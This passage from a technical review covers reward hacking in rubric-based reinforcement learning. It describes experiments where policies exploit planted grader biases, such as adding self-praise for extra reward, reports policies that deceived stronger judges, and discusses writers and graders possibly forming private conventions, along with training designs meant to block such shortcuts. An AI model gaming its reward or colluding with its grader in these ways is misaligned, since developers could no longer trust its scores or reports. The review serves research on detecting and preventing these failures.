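Each setting had only one training run, and all the judges were language models. Policies can also fool an outside panel. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated rewards, describes policies that were trained with reasoning judges and gave answers that also deceived the stronger judge meant to catch the problem.

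### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a grader has or when a policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which the experimenter plants the bias. The policy's reward is

$$R=R_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

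where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as praising itself. An answer with a clean score of 0.6 earns 1.1 if it adds self-praise. Exploitation becomes visible when $R$ keeps rising while $R_{\text{clean}}$ stalls or falls.

Wang and colleagues tested four biases on two datasets and trained only one model, Qwen3-4B. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It did so earlier when the feature favored by the bias already tended to appear in good answers, because ordinary training then reinforced the feature along with quality. If a criterion rewards a surface feature that often accompanies quality, that feature may therefore be among the first the policy exaggerates.

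The policy trained with the self-praise bias on health questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without a planted bias and 42.8 before training. But some policies that learned to exploit a bias lost little or nothing on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark. An agent that read only the training logs found all six cases, while monitors that examined each step separately missed three.

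The clean score also comes from a language model, so it has its own biases. But the same method could test a writer directly. An experimenter could plant a weakness in a frozen grader, for instance by making it pass any criterion that contains the word "clear" when the answer is long, and check whether the writer starts using that word. If the grader is also being trained, the experiment could show whether training removes the weakness or the pair comes to rely on it.

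### Why benchmark accuracy isn't enough

Li and colleagues also trained a policy on a conventional reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The reward model chose correctly on 86.4% of RewardBench 2, compared with 46.0% for EvoLM's rubrics and small grader. But the policy trained on it averaged 59.7%, the lowest of all the methods they compared, while EvoLM's policy averaged 69.3%. The Skywork policy matched the others on grade-school mathematics but scored 47.9% on HumanEval+, compared with 86.2% for EvoLM's.

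A benchmark averages a reward's mistakes over a fixed set of answers, while training a policy reinforces the mistakes that earn the highest reward. If a reward model overrates one rare kind of answer, its benchmark score may barely drop, but the policy can learn to produce that kind every time. Li and colleagues attribute Skywork's result to this kind of over-optimization. *Checking the Checkers* cites a similar case, in which a checklist grader was less accurate than specialized reward models on the original RewardBench but trained better policies.

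EvoLM's variants show the same weak connection between grader accuracy and policy performance. A frozen grader with 4 billion parameters raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 46.0% to 61.6% but lowered the policy's average from 69.3% to 66.5%. With a 14-billion-parameter grader, accuracy was 67.6% and the policy's average was 69.0%. Li and colleagues write that the most accurate variant never produced the best policy in their comparisons, but their table supports this in five of seven cases, and many of the differences between policies are under one point.

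Low benchmark accuracy is not a good sign, and it means that a test of joint training has to include training a policy on the resulting scores and having judges from outside the training check the policy's answers.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have made a full set of swaps between writers and graders that learned together. Suppose two training runs differ only in their random seeds, and each produces a writer and a grader. Let $A_{ij}$ be the accuracy when writer $i$ works with grader $j$. The advantage of working with one's own partner is

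$$C=\tfrac12(A_{11}+A_{22})-\tfrac12(A_{12}+A_{21})$$

With invented numbers, the matrix might look like this:

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Writer 1** | 75% | 70% |
| **Writer 2** | 72% | 73% |

Here $C$ is 74 − 71, or 3 points. Each writer and each grader appears once on each side of the subtraction, so if one is better than its counterpart, the difference cancels as long as the writer's and grader's contributions are additive. Such differences don't cancel in EvoLM's grader swap, so ability could still explain its result.

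Sun and colleagues' results fill three of the four cells for Rubric-ARM and GPT-OSS-120B. The missing cell is Rubric-ARM's grader with GPT-OSS-120B's rubrics. A result below 55.6% there would make $C$ positive. However, the assumption that abilities add up is doubtful for two such different models, and $C$ would include any advantage GPT-OSS-120B has with its own rubrics. Rubric-ARM's writer and grader are publicly available, so another group could run this test without training anything.

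A proper version would use perhaps five seeds, giving five original writer-grader pairs and 20 swapped ones. It would include the models from the warm-up and each later round, to show when any advantage appeared. It would also need runs in which only the writer or only the grader kept learning, because an advantage that arose only when both kept learning would be the best evidence of a convention between them.

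Swapping graders between seeds would miss a shortcut that every run had learned from the same labels. If all the graders came to treat "vivid language" as a cue to favour longer answers, their rubrics would be interchangeable and $C$ would be zero. The matrix therefore needs extra columns for graders of similar ability from other model families, and for people who apply the criteria by hand. A positive $C$ alone would show only co-adaptation. Evidence for collusion would be a rise in the pair's reward while the criteria, as applied by the human graders, favoured the better answer less often.

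## Training designs that limit co-adaptation

Nobody has measured how far Rubric-ARM's writer and grader have adapted to each other, but a developer can make particular shortcuts harder for the models to use. Updating the grader first, giving two models opposed rewards, and adding a frozen checker, as EvoRubric does, each address part of the problem. Other designs change what the grader may do with a rubric, what the writer sees, or how long the two models train together. Researchers have tested most of these with a frozen grader, so the evidence for pairs in which both models learn is mostly indirect.

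### Letting the grader reject the rubric

In C2, by Kawabata and Sugawara, the grader can reject a rubric as misleading and judge without it. Both models learn, but not from each other's updates.

The design came from tests of untrained rubrics, most of which barely changed the grader's confidence in the right answer. On the 300 examples described earlier, a randomly chosen rubric raised the Qwen3-8B grader's accuracy only from 61.0% to 62.4%, but good rubrics raised it to 74.7% and bad ones lowered it to 49.3%. A grader that could tell good rubrics from bad ones would therefore be much more accurate.

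To create training examples, Kawabata and Sugawara had the base model write 16 rubrics for each preference pair and then judge the pair under each one. They measured the model's confidence by its margin:

$$m=\ln p(\text{preferred answer})-\ln p(\text{rejected answer})$$

Let $m_0$ be the margin without a rubric and $m(r)$ the margin with rubric $r$. The rubric counts as helpful or misleading under these conditions:

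$$\text{helpful: } m(r)>\max(0,m_0),\qquad \text{misleading: } m(r)<\min(0,m_0)$$

Suppose the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 40% without a rubric, which is a margin of −0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 60% is helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% is misleading. A rubric that raises it only to 45% is neither, because the verdict is still wrong. Kawabata and Sugawara kept the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair, and dropped pairs that lacked either one.

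The writer learns from these rubrics through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two outputs more likely and the worse one less likely. The grader trains with GRPO on the same preference pairs, with a helpful rubric, a misleading one or none. When it has a rubric, it first labels the rubric helpful or misleading, then chooses an answer, and it earns a separate reward for getting each right. After training, if the grader labels a rubric misleading, the system discards its answer and runs the grader again without the rubric.

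The table shows the percentage of correct choices made by C2 and by graders built on the same base model. The "ordinary grader" was trained on the same preference labels but without rubrics.

| System | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 89.1 | 80.1 | 69.7 | 60.9 | 75.0 |
| Ordinary grader | 89.8 | 81.3 | 67.6 | 60.1 | 74.7 |
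| Ordinary grader, self-generated rubrics | 90.8 | 81.3 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| Ordinary grader, rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 91.3 | 84.6 | 73.9 | 63.9 | 78.4 |
| C2 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 78.5 |

C2 gained most on RM-Bench, which includes pairs where the worse answer has the more attractive style. With a weaker base model, Tulu3-8B, C2 averaged 58.3%, compared with 55.0% for the ordinary grader and 70.4% for the same grader with Qwen3-32B's rubrics.

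Kawabata and Sugawara also varied the mix of good and bad rubrics for the 300 examples. When the share of good ones fell from 90% to 10%, the ordinary Qwen grader's accuracy dropped from 73% to 52%, while C2's dropped only from 76% to 70%. With Tulu3 and mostly good rubrics, C2 did slightly worse than the ordinary grader (51% compared with 53%), probably because the weaker model rejected some useful rubrics.

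Their ablations also amount to a small swap test, because they paired the trained writer with the ordinary grader and an untrained writer with C2's grader. These are the averages over the first three benchmarks:

| Writer | Qwen3, ordinary grader | Qwen3, C2's grader | Tulu3, ordinary grader | Tulu3, C2's grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80.5 | 82.0 | 58.6 | 63.3 |
| Trained | 81.2 | 83.5 | 62.7 | 64.5 |

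If the writer had adapted to C2's grader, training the writer should have helped that grader more than the ordinary one. With Qwen3, C2's grader improved by 1.5 points and the ordinary grader by 0.7, although a difference this small could be chance. With Tulu3, the ordinary grader improved much more, by 4.1 points compared with 1.2 for C2's grader. C2's grader may have had less to gain there because it could already ignore bad rubrics. The results show no consistent sign of co-adaptation, as one would expect when neither model trains on the other's latest outputs.

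C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as the ordinary grader. With Qwen3, the ordinary grader was still about two points behind C2 when it used the same number of tokens for majority voting.

A weakness of the design is that it classes a rubric as helpful if it moves the base model towards the labelled answer, whatever the reason. For example, a rule about length can be classed as helpful if the labels favour long answers, and a valid rule about counting letters can be classed as misleading because the base model miscounts. The grader therefore learns to reject rubrics that produce wrong verdicts but may still accept irrelevant criteria that happen to produce right ones.

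C2's writer also sees both answers, and each of its rubrics has a passage of reasoning before the checklist. The writer could pick a winner and reveal it in that passage, and the grader would then be copying a verdict while appearing to apply criteria. The ablations don't include a writer that sees only the prompt, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from such copying.

### Hiding the answers from the writer

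*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader for AI agents that browse the web and fill in forms. The grader prompts existing models without training them. When a single model call both drafted the rubric and scored the agent, the model wrote criteria tailored to what the agent had done. For instance, if the user wanted a blue kettle and the agent chose a red one, the rubric might only require "adds a kettle to the cart". The grader now uses one call to write the rubric from the task alone and later calls to score the agent.

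The evidence for hiding the agent's behaviour comes from practical experience, not a controlled comparison. Over 32 rounds of development, the system's agreement with human labels rose from near 0 to about 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics account for roughly half of the improvement. But they also removed requirements the user had never stated and criteria that penalized the same mistake twice, so the separate effect of hiding the agent's behaviour is unknown.

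A writer that can't see the agent's behaviour can't anticipate everything that matters. For example, a user might want organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic. The writer marks such criteria as conditional, and a later step decides which apply. Another step looks for unrequested actions, such as buying a warranty, since no rubric could list them all in advance. Both steps depend on seeing the agent's behaviour, so they could reintroduce some tailoring of the criteria to that behaviour.

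Liu and Wang applied the same separation when preparing training data for ReVeR. A stronger model wrote each rubric from the prompt alone, then scored the two answers separately. They used the preference label only to decide which examples to keep, and kept 30,310 of 41,388 pairs.

After learning to imitate these rubrics, ReVeR's writer agreed with expert rubrics more than Rubric-ARM's did, with F1 scores of 32.1 versus 23.6 on chat prompts and 46.3 versus 34.9 on instruction-following prompts. Rubric-ARM's writer had first learned from rubrics based on contrasts between answers, but the systems also used different base models and training data. The expert rubrics came from RubricBench, whose experts also wrote from the prompt alone, so the benchmark may favor ReVeR's method.

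Answers hidden from the writer still influence its reward, so it can learn general habits that suit its grader. As described earlier, reward training against a frozen grader lowered this writer's agreement with experts, even though it saw only prompts.

### Training with several graders

EvoLM trained its rubric writer with one frozen Qwen grader, and the resulting rubrics helped another Qwen grader far more consistently than they helped graders from other families. Li and colleagues also trained versions of the writer with five small frozen graders: two Qwen models and one each from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. With several graders, the writer should get less reward for a phrase that only one of them misreads.

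In two of these versions, the writer's reward was

$$R=w_m\bar m+w_fF+w_\kappa\hat\kappa$$

where $\bar m$ is the average gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, and $F$ is 1 if the rubric has the right format. The term $\hat\kappa$ measures how far the graders agree, beyond chance, on which answer is better. It uses a statistic called Fleiss's kappa, with negative values set to 0. The "gap" version used weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the "gap and agreement" version used 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A third version, "votes and agreement", replaced the gap and format terms with the share of graders that chose the preferred answer, $\bar v$:

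$$R=\bar v-(1-\hat\kappa)$$

Each cell below gives the percentage of correct choices on RewardBench 2 and then on JudgeBench.

| Writer | Qwen3-1.7B as grader | Qwen3-8B as grader | OLMo-3-7B as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.2 / 36.6 | 39.7 / 49.3 | 40.5 / 37.9 |
| One training grader | 46.0 / 44.4 | 62.4 / 63.4 | 43.9 / 40.2 |
| Five, gap | 46.2 / 49.3 | 61.2 / 62.6 | 38.3 / 38.0 |
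| Five, gap and agreement | 45.1 / 45.7 | 61.9 / 66.1 | 39.5 / 31.1 |
| Five, votes and agreement | 45.7 / 50.4 | 63.5 / 63.2 | 45.1 / 46.2 |

The versions with five graders did not consistently beat the single-grader version, although Li and colleagues write that they did. With OLMo as the grader, the two versions that used the score gap did worse than the single-grader version on both benchmarks, and worse than the untrained writer on RewardBench 2. Only the version based on votes helped OLMo, by 1.2 points on RewardBench 2 and 6.0 on JudgeBench.

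The difference may come from how the rewards combine the graders' judgments. If one grader gives the preferred answer a lead of 0.9 and the other four put it behind by 0.1, the average gap is still positive, at 0.1. One grader with a large gap can therefore outweigh four that rank the answers the other way, which can't happen when each grader has one vote.

The agreement term is also odd because Fleiss's kappa is meant for ratings of many items. For a single pair judged by five graders, it equals −0.25 whether the vote splits 4–1 or 3–2, and it is undefined for a unanimous vote. If the training code calculates kappa for each pair and treats unanimity as perfect agreement, the term rewards unanimity even when every grader is wrong. Under the third reward, five wrong votes would then score 0, which is higher than the −0.2 for four right votes and one wrong one.

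OLMo-3-7B also didn't come from an entirely new model family, since the five graders included an older OLMo model. Li and colleagues' comparison left out Mistral, on which the single-grader writer had given mixed results. Policies trained with any of the versions did about as well as before, but every answer needs five scores instead of one.

Several graders can also share a weakness. The weak and strong graders that Mahmoud and colleagues compared made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, and a rubric that exploits such a mistake would satisfy all five graders. If the graders were learning too, training on the same rubrics could make them more alike.

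### Keeping criteria that predict correct answers

*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses an answer key to decide which criteria count. The paper's system, RLCER, trains one model both to solve mathematics problems and to write criteria for the reasoning in its solutions. A separate, frozen grader checks whether each solution meets each criterion.

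The model writes eight solutions to a question, and the answer key marks each one right or wrong. Let $v_k$ be a list of eight ones and zeros recording which solutions meet criterion $k$, and let $z$ be a similar list recording which are correct. RLCER keeps the criterion only if

$$\operatorname{corr}(v_k,z)>0.2\quad\text{and}\quad\operatorname{std}(v_k)>0$$

The second condition removes criteria that every solution meets or every solution fails. The writer's reward is the share of its criteria that pass, plus a point for correct formatting. An easy criterion therefore earns nothing unless it also predicts correct answers.

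Suppose four of the eight solutions are right. A criterion met by three right solutions and one wrong one has a correlation of 0.5 and passes, while one met by two of each has a correlation of 0 and fails.

But eight solutions are too few for a strict test. With four right and four wrong, any criterion met by more right solutions than wrong ones has a correlation of at least 0.25. If a criterion is unrelated to correctness and each solution has an even chance of meeting it, it will pass 36% of the time. If all eight solutions are right, or all are wrong, no criterion can pass, so the writer learns nothing about its criteria from very easy or very hard questions.

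The solver's reward limits the damage from bad criteria. The solver receives 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus a rubric score between 0 and 1. A right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so no rubric can make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. EvoLM lacks this safeguard, so a rubric that states the wrong answer can train its policy to repeat the error.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, RLCER did better than training on correctness alone on six of seven reasoning benchmarks, with an average gain of 1.3 points. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average gain was 0.9 points. When Sheng and colleagues rewarded the writer for criteria that passed, the average correlation between meeting the criteria and being right rose, and the criteria became harder for the solver to meet. Without that reward, the correlation stayed flat and the criteria became easier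 to meet. This is direct evidence that an answer key can counter a drift towards easy criteria, at least when the grader is frozen.

They also trained the solver on the rubric score alone. It improved, whereas a solver trained on random scores did not. This doesn't show that the criteria work without an anchor, because the answer key still determined which criteria were kept.

Li and colleagues' comparison covered a wider range of tasks and was less favourable to RLCER. A policy trained with RLCER averaged 66.7% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a policy trained on rubrics from an untrained writer. RLCER's policy would have had the higher average without one set of logic puzzles, on which it scored 69.1% and the other policy 84.3%.

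A criterion can also predict correct answers without describing good reasoning. If long solutions often run out of space before reaching an answer, a criterion that rewards brevity will pass the test whether or not brevity helps. The writer might also tailor its criteria to the one solution it sees beforehand. Its instructions repeatedly forbid this and require a rubric that scores that solution below the midpoint.

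RLCER's larger limitation is that it needs answers that a key can check, and Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested it elsewhere. Preference labels can't easily replace the key. With only two answers, the correlation is 1, −1 or undefined, so the test only shows whether the criterion favours the preferred answer. Any bias in the labels would therefore bias the test.

For open-ended tasks, a developer could instead give the writer a trusted reference answer that isn't one of the answers being graded. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubric writer had reference answers and 32.0 when it didn't. Ding and colleagues use expert rubrics as the reference, and a judge model rates how closely the generated rubric matches them on a scale from 0 to 10. Both methods need experts or a stronger model to supply the reference,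 and a writer that relies on it too heavily may penalize good answers that take a different approach.

### Penalties for moving away from the starting model

Most of these systems penalize the KL divergence, a measure of how much a model's current probabilities differ from its original ones. The penalty discourages a writer from filling its rubrics with strange phrases that only its grader responds to.

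How costly depends on the penalty's weight. Suppose the starting writer includes "vivid language" in 5% of its rubrics and the trained writer includes it in 50%. The KL divergence for that choice is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.05}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.95}=0.83$$

EvoLM gives the penalty a weight of 0.001, so the penalty for this change is about 0.0008. A successful rubric's advantage in GRPO is often close to 1, so a penalty this small would hardly discourage the phrase. A much larger weight would also discourage useful changes, such as replacing short labels with specific checks.

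The penalty matters more when the writer and the grader share parameters. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, train one model to write three criteria for each step that a question-answering agent takes and to score the step against them. Writing and scoring both change during training, as does the agent. If $s_t$ is the score for step $t$, and $R$ is 1 when the agent's final answer is right and 0 otherwise, the model minimizes

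$$\Big(\sum_t s_t-R\Big)^2+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The first term requires only that the scores add up to the outcome. Tian and colleagues warn that without the second term, the model could turn its rubrics into meaningless strings that give convenient scores. The scoring error doesn't directly train the choice of words, but it changes parameters that the writer also uses, so the wording can drift.

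The trained rubrics remained meaningful. When GPT-4o-mini read each rubric and picked the action it referred to from four candidates, it was right between 42% and 55% of the time, depending on the dataset and base model, compared with 25% for guessing. Removing the rubric text lowered the Qwen agent's score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, from 42.8% to 39.8%. But Tian and colleagues' main ablations keep the penalty, so how much it helped keep the rubrics meaningful is unknown.

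A penalty on the writer's wording can't stop the grader from interpreting an ordinary phrase in a new way. The fluency reward in Lee and colleagues' translation experiment had the same limitation. Penalizing changes to the grader's verdicts makes such reinterpretation less likely, but also makes it harder for the grader to correct its original mistakes.

### Shorter partnerships, resets and new partners

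Two models have less chance to adapt to each other if they spend less time training together. Li and colleagues tested this with EvoLM's writer and policy, keeping the grader frozen. They trained the writer while the policy stayed fixed, then froze the writer and trained the policy. The resulting policies averaged 68.0% and 68.3%, depending on how the writer's preference pairs were made, compared with 69.3% when writer and policy training alternated as usual. One programming benchmark accounted for half of the smaller, 1.0-point gap.

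Periodic resets would interrupt co-adaptation between the writer and grader without ending joint training. Most of the evidence comes from outside rubric training. In Rita and colleagues' signalling games, restarting the listener and stopping its training early improved the speaker's language. Kirchner and colleagues restarted both the prover and the verifier in every round. No published study seems to have tried either approach with a rubric writer and a learning grader.

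Resetting the grader could also make easy criteria more attractive to the writer. In the criteria game, the deep criterion is the better choice only when the grader has practised it; otherwise the surface criterion is better. A reset removes that practice, so the grader would need to train again on a varied set of rubrics before the writer's next phase. Without that training, the reset might break up a private convention but push the writer towards surface criteria such as sentence length.

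Changing partners would avoid this drawback. A developer could train several writers and graders in parallel and pair them at random in each round, so that a convention specific to one pair would stop earning rewards. EvoLM's training with five graders is the closest test of this idea on rubrics, but those graders were frozen. Tian and colleagues tried different pairings of agent and rubric model. A Qwen agent scored 42.8% with a Qwen rubric model and 41.4% with a Llama one, while a Llama agent scored 36.4% with a Llama rubric model and 37.2% with a Qwen one. Pairing models from the same family gave no clear advantage, but each pair stayed together throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of changing partners. New partners also wouldn't remove a shortcut that every pair learns from the same biased labels.

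| Design | Shortcut it blocks | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader may reject the rubric | Following criteria that lead to a wrong verdict | C2 averaged 78.5%, compared with 74.7% for a grader trained without rubrics | The writer sees both answers, and "helpful" criteria may be invalid |
| The writer sees only the prompt | Passing on a verdict, or tailoring criteria to the answers | Practical experience from Rosset and colleagues, and closer agreement with experts in ReVeR | The reward can still teach habits that suit the grader |
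| Several graders | Wording that only one grader misreads | Mixed results in EvoLM, with a clear gain for OLMo only when graders voted | Weaknesses that all the graders share |
| Criteria must predict correct answers | Easy criteria unrelated to correctness | RLCER gained 0.9 to 1.3 points on average over training on correctness alone | Needs checkable answers, and chance correlations can pass |
| Penalty for leaving the starting model | Meaningless or unusual wording | Used in ARCO and EvoLM, but with no clear test of its effect on rubrics | Ordinary phrases with a changed meaning |
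| Writer and policy trained in sequence | Mutual adaptation between writer and policy | EvoLM's policy lost about one point | Untested with a learning grader |
| Resets or new partners | Conventions that build up over many rounds | Resets helped in signalling games, but neither design has a direct test with a learning grader | Shared label bias, and weaker graders after a reset |
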